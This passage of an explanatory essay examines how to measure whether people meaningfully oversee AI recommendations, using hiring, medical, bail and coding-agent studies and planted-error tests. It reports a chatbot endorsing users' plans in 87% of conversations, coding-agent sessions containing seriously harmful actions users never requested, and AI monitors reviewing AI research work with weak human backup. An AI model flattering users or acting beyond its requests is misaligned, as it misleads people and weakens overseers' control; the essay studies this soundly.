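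GPT-4 sent more applicants to interviews, so some of its lead must come from the larger number interviewed. Awuah and colleagues therefore compared only the 50 or so top-ranked applicants in each arm. About 49% of GPT-4's top-ranked applicants received an offer, against 32% of those ranked highest by evaluators working on their own. In this comparison, they could not distinguish GPT-4's results from those of the evaluators who had seen its grades.

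Some of the overrides seem to reflect evaluators' judgments about whether applicants had used AI, which GPT-4 was not assessing. By the researchers' count, applicants had used AI to write about 45% of the essays. The rubric did not cover AI use, but evaluators grew harsher on such essays as they graded more of them, and they overrode GPT-4 on 58% of them compared with 50% of the rest. GPT-4's written rationales made evaluators follow it more often only when the essay was not AI-written. An employer might well want to know that an applicant had not written their own essay. But two evaluators grading the same essay agreed only 44% of the time, while GPT-4 gave the same grade on a second attempt about 80% of the time, so some of what looks like independent judgment in the overrides is probably noise.

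Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would help to separate the two, but nobody can calculate them here because an essay has no correct grade. The experiment can only compare whole arms. Its final test was the non-profit's own interview day, and an applicant who does well there may not teach well.

The design also affected the first grades, because people who know that help is coming do not give quite the same first answer as they would alone. Evaluators learned as soon as they opened an application whether they would see GPT-4's grades. When they expected to see them, they spent about 10% less time reaching their own. They still took 13–17% longer overall, mainly because they stopped to reconsider when GPT-4 disagreed.

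### Advice from chatbots

Researchers can measure the effect of advice without a first answer by giving different people opposite advice. Krügel and colleagues asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read a conversation in which ChatGPT recommended either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Of those advised to sacrifice one life, 70% said it was right to push the stranger, compared with 27% of those advised against it. The answer therefore depended on the advice for at least 43% of people. Giving only ChatGPT's verdict, without its arguments, made no significant difference (77% compared with 23%), and neither did attributing the advice to a human "moral advisor".

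The 43 points may overstate the influence of advice outside the experiment. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 1,269 participants who could correctly recall who had advised them and what the advice was, which leaves out people who skimmed it. The design also doesn't show which participants changed their minds.

People can also like advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants the chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person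 and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

One reason may be that the advice gave participants little to act on. The chatbot endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, and outright challenges were very rare. A person who hears that the plan is fine and sticks to it has neither followed nor resisted the advice, so the weight of advice is undefined. When advisers did suggest an amount, the average was about £36 for both the chatbot and the humans, so the two kinds of adviser weren't steering people toward different amounts either.

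The finding of no effect is also less certain than it sounds. The chatbot group and the group without advice differed by £4.60, but the published test statistics are consistent with a true difference anywhere from a fall of about £10 to a rise of £1. Only the people who received advice had to state a first preference, so the comparison can't separate any effect of asking for it from the effect of the conversation.

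People seem to look for different things in an adviser depending on how much power it will have. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. For new tasks, participants declined all three advisers 12% of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act for them. The study did not test whether anyone followed the advice.

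### The three reviewers give a first answer

Suppose the benefits office makes its three reviewers record a decision on each of the 1,000 applications before they see the AI's recommendation. The independent reviewer already works this way. The copier and the random overrider have no opinion on any application, so suppose they toss a coin for each first answer. Each of them will then have first answers that differ from the AI's recommendations on about 500 applications.

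The table also includes a guesser, who tosses a coin for every application and never changes the result.

| Reviewer | First answers that differ from the AI's | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 500 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Random overrider | 500 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 836 |
| Independent reviewer | 80 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 940 |
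| Guesser | 500 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500 |

The switch fraction distinguishes the original three reviewers, which the override rate could not do. The random overrider's switch fraction is 92% because the final answer follows the AI on 92% of applications, regardless of the coin flip. The overrider also goes against the AI on about 40 applications where the coin flip had matched the AI's recommendation. The switch fraction leaves these out, but they would be a useful warning sign, since people with a real opinion rarely abandon it after learning that the AI agrees.

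Krügel and colleagues' opposite-advice design would put the three in the same order. If the AI's recommendation on every file were reversed, the copier would reverse every decision and the independent reviewer would reverse none. The random overrider's approval rate on a given file would move by 84 percentage points, from 92% to 8%.

However, the guesser, who gets half the applications wrong, has the same switch fraction, relative AI reliance and perfect relative self-reliance as the independent reviewer. These measures record what people do with advice once they have an answer, and a person can hold on to a worthless answer as firmly as a good one. Never switching also leaves the independent reviewer with 20 wrong decisions that the AI had right.

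In all four rows, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 100%, because none of these reviewers uses the advice to work out who is right. The independent reviewer used judgment in the first answers, which are 94% correct, compared with 50% for the guesser. The office could learn this only by checking the first answers against the right ones.

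## Planted errors shown to coders, physicians and recruiters

The benefits office could find out who is checking its recommendations by slipping in some wrong ones. A manager takes a file whose right answer is already known, changes the recommendation to the wrong one, puts the file in an ordinary day's pile and waits to see what the reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects:

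catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected / wrong recommendations shown

Planted errors let a manager measure how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations, because the manager knows that approving a planted error is a mistake. A log of overrides does not show whether the recommendations that reviewers kept were right. The manager needs the right answer only for the planted files, and reviewers do not have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, a step that might change how they work.

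The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance for auditors, includes a similar test among its options, called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

### Why the catch rate needs a second figure

If the manager had planted the 100 wrong recommendations among the benefits office's 1,000, the copier would have caught none of them, the random overrider 8 on average, and the independent reviewer 60.

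A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 errors, so the manager also needs to know how many correct recommendations each reviewer rejects. The table again includes the guesser who tosses a coin.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected (catch rate) | Right recommendations rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 900 (0%) | 0 points |
| Random overrider | 8 of 100 (8%) | 72 of 900 (8%) | 0 points |
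| Independent reviewer | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 900 (2%) | 58 points |
| Guesser | 50 of 100 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 0 points |

The difference is zero for anyone whose rejections are unrelated to whether the recommendation is right. It therefore identifies the guesser, even though the guesser's relative self-reliance was perfect, like the independent reviewer's. The guesser scored 50% because guessing on a yes-or-no question catches half of all errors on average.

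A low catch rate does not prove rubber-stamping. A caseworker who reads every page but does not know the residency rules will miss errors about residency, just as one who never opened the file would.

### Developers approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs code for developers. Its maker, Anthropic, designed it to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

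Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users are clicking reflexively, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate fits both explanations. Users can say no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. But a developer may reject a good plan just to ask for something different, and a plan is worth more of the developer's time than one command among dozens because it shapes all the work that follows.

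The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. This could move the approval rate either way. Users who silence routine prompts leave the riskier ones in the count. Some users who never read prompts may also have switched them off, so they are no longer counted.

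Anthropic also paid for a planted-error test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

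Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between about 12% and 16%. It was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners decide on permissions, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

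The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say how many testers had seen 50 prompts when the planted one appeared, or whether the vendor chose the moment at random. People who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among the late results. If so, part of the decline reflects a change in who was tested rather than testers becoming less careful.

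It is also unclear whether testers were more or less careful than ordinary users. They had no stake in the code, so they may have read it less closely than a developer whose own work was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people try harder. The command was clearly dangerous, so subtler ones would presumably have got past more testers.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6%, like an average override rate, does not show whether a few testers read everything or all of them read a little. An employer would need to retrain or reassign people if only a few read everything, but cut the number of prompts if everyone reads a little.

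Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the test when it made an automated check the default in place of human approval, and it reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. It did not report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate the table's second figure for them. An independent repeat with developers working on their own projects would be more useful than a larger sample of the same kind.

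Anthropic's figures suggest that adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. Six is a small number, but it isn't evidence that people are good at catching what the software misses.

Anthropic also looked at real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with human approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible if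 such prompts are few, because the testers did much better early on, but the study did not test it.

Catch rates may matter most for AI companies' own staff. Pistillo and colleagues explain that AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI research work inside these companies and pass possible problems to human reviewers. Outside testers have planted failures in records of agents' work to see what the monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers. They propose giving those reviewers a detection score. A falling score would mean that people were handing over more of the review while becoming less able to take it back if the monitors failed.

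### Physicians and a failing AI for heart sounds

In a trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians and medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Participants had to make a diagnosis in every case, so inattention is a less likely explanation for their mistakes than for those of developers, who can approve a prompt without reading it.

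The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand so that they got worse with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

| Block | Wrong recommendations | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
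| 1 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 60% | Above the AI's, below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 50% | Above the AI's, below physicians' unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 58.3% |

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy of 58.3% is also the share of errors they caught. That is far higher than the testers' 13.6%, but random guessing would have caught 50%.

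Schlicker and colleagues expected physicians to catch more errors if they had to decide before seeing the recommendation. They randomly assigned half the group to answer first and then revise if they wished. In the last block, this half caught 52.1% of the errors, while those who saw the recommendation first caught 64.6%. The gap could be due to chance, since the published averages and spreads are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The trial therefore does not show that answering first does harm, but it found no sign of the benefit that Buçinca and co-authors found.

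The physicians' first answers help to explain the decline. Their accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even though the last block had the mismatched pictures. If tiredness or harder recordings had caused the decline, the first answers should have got worse too. The final answers did get worse, so the physicians must have given up some correct diagnoses after seeing wrong advice.

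Physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell across the blocks even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. A physician can reject six wrong recommendations out of ten and attribute every one to a difficult recording. A hospital is better placed to notice that the AI is failing, because it can see all its physicians' disagreements with the AI together. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions. A sudden rise in the override rate across a department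 would be a reason to check the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians working without it.

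The experiment exaggerates some features of real malfunctions. Half of the 40 recommendations were wrong, the blocks always came in the same order, and the AI became unreliable within about an hour of work instead of gradually over months. The physicians also had no patient in front of them and no other test results to consult.

### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

Some errors do not show up in any single recommendation. An AI may be right to recommend a white candidate or a Black candidate for a particular job, so a preference for one race becomes visible only over many recommendations.

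*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports a University of Washington experiment that tested whether people correct this kind of error. The researchers recruited 528 people online and gave each one four lists of five job candidates, with four minutes to choose three for interview. Four candidates on each list were equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any list from which a participant chose that person.

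Participants judged the first list without an AI. The other three lists came in random order, with recommendations that the researchers had written to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates or reversed those rates to favour non-white candidates. The severely biased ones recommended only white or only non-white candidates.

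The table shows how often the AI's recommendations favoured white candidates and how often most of a participant's choices were white. Some of the jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and others were low paid, such as housekeeper.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
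| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference without an AI or with a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. With a severely biased AI, their choices shifted most of the way toward its recommendations but not all the way, moving between two-thirds and four-fifths of the distance from the choices made without an AI. Laboratory studies of advice typically find a smaller shift, of 32% to 48%.

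"Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). "Willing" may be unfair to the participants, because each saw only one list with moderately biased recommendations, and nobody can detect a moderate bias from one list. Following the AI was also a reasonable way to choose among four equally qualified candidates. An employer would find such a bias by counting recommendations over hundreds of lists, and could not expect the person reading each list to catch it.

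The AI influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as low quality. They were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. The university also reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

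The participants were not recruiters, and the choices had no consequences for anyone. There is some evidence that real recruiters pay attention unevenly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that some employers rubber-stamped the scores of lower-scoring candidates or did not intervene at all. In its case study, a manager whose training says to review every candidate reads the "green" ones closely and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. This manager would probably notice an unsuitable candidate planted among the greens but miss a strong candidate planted among the reds, so the test result would depend on where the employer put the error.

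### Errors that are too obvious, too rare or expected

Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. The simplest way to make them is to reverse correct recommendations. The benefits office's independent reviewer would catch about 98% of errors made this way, but catches only 60% of the AI's real errors, which tend to be on harder applications.

The office could instead reuse real errors from the past, such as refusals that applicants overturned on appeal. These are more realistic than planted errors, but they leave out errors nobody has noticed, which are likely to be the hardest to catch.

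Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. If people also tend to miss omissions, a test made up only of inserted mistakes would overstate how well they catch errors. A caseworker, for example, might spot an income that doesn't match a payslip but not notice that a second payslip is missing.

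If the office plants ten errors, the random overrider has a 43% chance of catching none of them, and the test couldn't then distinguish them from the copier. With 50 planted errors, the chance drops to under 2%, but a reviewer whose AI seldom makes a mistake would see far more errors in the test than in normal work and might become more alert. Anthropic avoided this by planting one error per person and pooling the results of more than a thousand people. This gives a precise average but almost no information about any individual.

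Reviewers may also change their behaviour because they expect errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts of financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. According to its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not in the pattern they had predicted. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a busy caseworker faces much the same calculation. If one case in ten thousand has an error, skimming may be the sensible choice, and a low catch rate would not show that the caseworker is lazy.

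A manager who announces that some files contain planted errors will therefore probably get a higher catch rate than one who doesn't. The announcement spoils a test meant to show how people work on an ordinary day, but it may be the most useful part of a test meant to keep them alert, as long as the planting never stops. Either way, the office has to intercept the planted decisions before they take effect, or a qualified applicant could be denied a payment because of a test.

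### When neither answer is wrong

Researchers can plant errors only in decisions that have a right answer, and many decisions do not have one. An analyst, for example, may have two defensible ways to handle the same data. Researchers can still measure the AI's influence on such decisions by randomly assigning people to receive opposite advice, as Krügel and co-authors did with the trolley problem.

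Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports an October 2026 trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. On four analytical decisions, a coin flip the analysts didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

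They followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant that the preference had no effect. The coin flips on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final policy recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Every option was defensible, so this result does not mean that the analysts did poor work. It also does not show whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along with it. Their own accounts didn't reliably reveal its influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

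## The Dane County trial that randomised a bail recommendation

The analysts in the October 2026 trial always had an AI agent. An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge saw a recommendation in real bail hearings, so researchers could compare the same judge's decisions with and without it.

### A print-out for even-numbered cases

In Dane County, a court commissioner acts as the judge at a person's first hearing after an arrest and chooses between two main kinds of bail. A signature bond lets the person leave jail without paying anything up front. Cash bail keeps the person in jail until they deposit a set sum with the court.

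The recommendation comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which, like VioGén, is a fixed formula. It uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge, but not race or gender. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A second set of rules combines these with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

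Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the trial as the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Earlier studies, including one of bail decisions in Kentucky, relied on court records or hypothetical cases. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner received a print-out of the scores and recommendation if the number was even. For odd numbers, the software blocked printing.

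The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to an interim report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings. Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

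The main analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, PNAS, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers tracked whether each person missed a court date, was arrested for a new crime, or was arrested for a new violent crime.

### Decisions with and without the recommendation

Statisticians describe a trial like this with potential outcomes, the results that would occur under each condition, including the one that did not happen. D is 1 if the commissioner sets cash bail and 0 if he allows a signature bond. For each case, D(1) is his decision if he sees the recommendation and D(0) is his decision if he does not. The recommendation's effect on his decision in that case is D(1) − D(0).

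Nobody can observe both decisions for the same case, because the commissioner hears it only once. But random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so the difference between their cash bail rates estimates the average of D(1) − D(0).

This average was close to zero. The commissioner set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the print-out and 25.6% with it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the case counts behind these rates in the preprint of the same paper, and the counts also show how he responded to each recommendation.

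| PSA's recommendation | Cash bail set without the print-out | Cash bail set with the print-out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

The print-out made the commissioner harsher when it recommended cash bail and more lenient when it recommended a signature bond. The two changes nearly cancelled out. The average effect on decisions can therefore be zero even when the recommendation changes some of them.

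A better measure of the PSA's influence is how much more often the commissioner agreed with it when he could see it. He agreed in 69.9% of cases without the print-out and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2 points). The print-out changed between 5% and 6% of his decisions if seeing a recommendation never pushed him away from it, and more if it sometimes did, for example because he thought a recommendation looked careless.

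The commissioner agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases when he had no recommendation to follow, so an auditor couldn't conclude from the 75.5% alone that he was mostly following it. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and a person who set it at random in 25% would agree with the PSA 57% of the time. Much of the rest presumably arises because the commissioner's decisions and the PSA's formula both depend partly on criminal history.

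The print-out cut disagreements from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of a little under a fifth. That is close to the share of disagreements in which evaluators in the Ghana hiring experiment switched to GPT-4's grade. The Dane County researchers got their figure without asking the commissioner for a first answer in every case, but they can calculate it only for the group, whereas the Ghana researchers knew which evaluators had switched on which essays.

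The trial measures the AI's influence directly because it varied the advice and kept the commissioner the same. To measure the remaining human influence directly, researchers would need to give different people the same advice, which is possible when a court assigns cases to judges at random. In Dane County, they can only infer that influence from how often the commissioner overrode the advice. When he had the print-out, he departed from the recommendation in 232 of 948 cases, so using the PSA alone would have changed 232 decisions. However, someone who overrode the recommendation at random could produce the same number.

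The commissioner rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, so he was probably not overriding at random. But a general preference for leniency would be enough to explain the difference. To find out whether his overrides were good decisions, the researchers had to look at what people did after their hearings.

### Judging bail decisions with half the evidence missing

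Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of decision as wrong. In a false negative, a person gets a signature bond and is then arrested for a new crime. In a false positive, a person gets cash bail but would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. Cash bail is unnecessary in the second case, at least as a precaution against crime.

Researchers can see the first kind of error but not the second. If someone gets cash bail, nobody can observe what that person would have done on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes researchers can see, so they cannot know the commissioner's total error rate.

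Randomisation makes it possible to know the difference between two error rates without knowing either of them. The lottery gives both groups the same share of people, on average, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In each group,

share who would stay out of trouble = share on signature bonds who did + share on cash bail who would have

The total is the same for both groups, so any change in trouble-free signature bonds, which researchers can observe, must come with an equal and opposite change in needless bail. If trouble-free signature bonds are one point higher with the print-out, needless bail must be one point lower.

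The counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data show how this works. Of the 943 people who had hearings without the print-out, 211 (22.4%) got signature bonds and were arrested again, and 494 (52.4%) got signature bonds and were not. Of the 948 who had hearings with it, the figures were 202 (21.3%) and 503 (53.1%). With the print-out, releases followed by an arrest fell by 1.1 percentage points and needless bail fell by 0.7, so errors fell by 1.7 points in total (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

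The sampling error on that total is about plus or minus 7 points, so the true effect could be anything from 9 points fewer errors to 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant effect on either kind of error or on the total, whether overall or for any group defined by race or gender. The result rules out a very large improvement, but a trial of this size could easily miss a small, useful one.

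### The PSA and a language model deciding alone

The PSA did not set bail on its own for any group in the trial, but researchers know what it recommended in every case. When it recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, they also know what the person did next. The only missing outcomes that matter are for people who got cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, 89 in the group without the print-out and 70 in the group with it.

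Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the difference between the PSA and the commissioner. At one end, they assume that no one in this small group would have been arrested, and at the other that everyone would have been. The range is fairly narrow because the commissioner seldom set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond.

Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the commissioner imposed, with no significant difference in the rate of releases followed by an arrest. This comparison is the best evidence in the trial that his overrides reflected judgment.

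The paper's abstract makes a slightly stronger claim, that replacing the judge with an algorithm makes decisions less accurate. Whether that is true depends on how bad each kind of error is. Overall, the commissioner does clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, neither the commissioner nor the PSA does clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. The evidence for the commissioner is stronger on missed court dates and violent crime, where the 2024 preprint found that the PSA alone made significantly more errors in total.

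Missed court dates are arguably a fairer test than new arrests. Greiner and colleagues explain that Wisconsin law allows cash bail only in the amount needed to make sure a person returns to court, and that the commissioner's main concern was whether people would return. The PNAS paper, which had limited space, mostly reports new arrests.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to choose between a signature bond and cash bail using the same information as the PSA. It too imposed substantially more needless bail than the commissioner, overall and in every group by race and gender. Most comparisons of releases followed by an arrest showed no significant difference. The model is now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of what a current one would do. It also did not have the police account or the lawyers' arguments that the commissioner heard, which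 a court could easily give an AI.

Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the cases in which the PSA was worth showing. Their best rule was to show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even this rule reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### What happened in the whole trial

The 1,891 cases were interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report on the full trial, which reached a similar conclusion. The print-out moved decisions modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the commissioner had the print-out and 58% when he did not.

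These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the print-out and 27% without it, and missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either. One likely reason is that the PSA did not predict risk well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that bail seems to have prevented little misconduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a more lenient bond but not on a stricter one.

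If that is right, it weakens the scoring used in the PNAS paper. Under that scoring, a signature bond is a mistake if the person would be arrested again, even when cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what would happen on a signature bond, since comparing it with what would happen on cash bail requires stronger assumptions. The commissioner's decisions may have greatly affected who had to pay for release while having very little effect on who committed crimes.

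Other courts have had similar results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

### A judge who learns the tool

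The comparison between even and odd cases assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect the decision in another. The commissioner gave the researchers a reason to doubt this when he told them that, as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing its results in cases without a print-out. He could not be sure of his guesses, because the staff who prepared the print-outs searched more records than he could.

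If he used those guesses, the odd-numbered cases do not show how he would have decided in a county without the PSA. D(0) is then the decision of someone who has already learned part of the tool, so the measured effect shrinks. Ben-Michael and colleagues include only each person's first arrest, partly to make spillover between cases less likely. This stops the commissioner from remembering a particular person's scores, but he can still remember how the formula works.

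He was sure the print-out helped him. When the researchers asked him in December 2019, he said he would "be astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail.

It is also unclear which part of the print-out influenced the commissioner, since it listed the person's record as well as the scores. He said he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether the person had another case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid less attention to the final recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. He also often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the print-out. The trial measures the combined effect of all this, so the 5.6-point rise in agreement may be due more to better information about criminal records than to deference to an algorithm.

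Another problem is that the trial gave the commissioner a recommendation in only half of his cases. A judge who sees the tool every other time may be less inclined to rely on it than one who sees it every time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this with a judge whose responsiveness, meaning the chance of following a recommendation the judge would otherwise disagree with, depends on past exposure:

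responsiveness = b + a × share of earlier cases with a recommendation

Suppose b is 0.1, a is 0.4, and the judge would disagree with the tool in 30% of cases. In a trial that shows the tool in half of cases, responsiveness settles at 0.3 and the tool changes 9% of the decisions in which it appears. If the county adopted it for every case, responsiveness would rise to 0.5 and the tool would change 15% of decisions. The trial would have understated the effect of full adoption by six percentage points, even with perfect randomisation.

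A trial that shows the tool in half the cases can also overstate its effect. In a second model, judges become less responsive as they see more high-risk warnings, perhaps because they can act on only so many.

Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected spillover that depends on the overall share of cases with a print-out. The test reshuffles which cases had the print-out, but every reshuffle still gives the commissioner a print-out in about half of his cases, so this kind of spillover would look the same each time.

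Raji and Liu then reused the Dane County data to simulate courts with two or three judges who behaved according to their models. Assigning the tool to judges in different proportions changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how much the design of a trial could matter if judges behave this way. It isn't evidence that the commissioner behaved this way, and only 154 of the 1,891 people in the data were non-white women.

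### Four effects of using a tool over time

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that repeated use of a tool has several effects, and that trials should estimate them separately. For example, a reviewer's accuracy at the benefits office might depend on past use of the tool as well as on whether it is available today.

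| Past use of the tool | Tool available today | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 80% |
| None | Yes | 84% |
| Every case for a year | Yes | 78% |
| Every case for a year | No | 74% |

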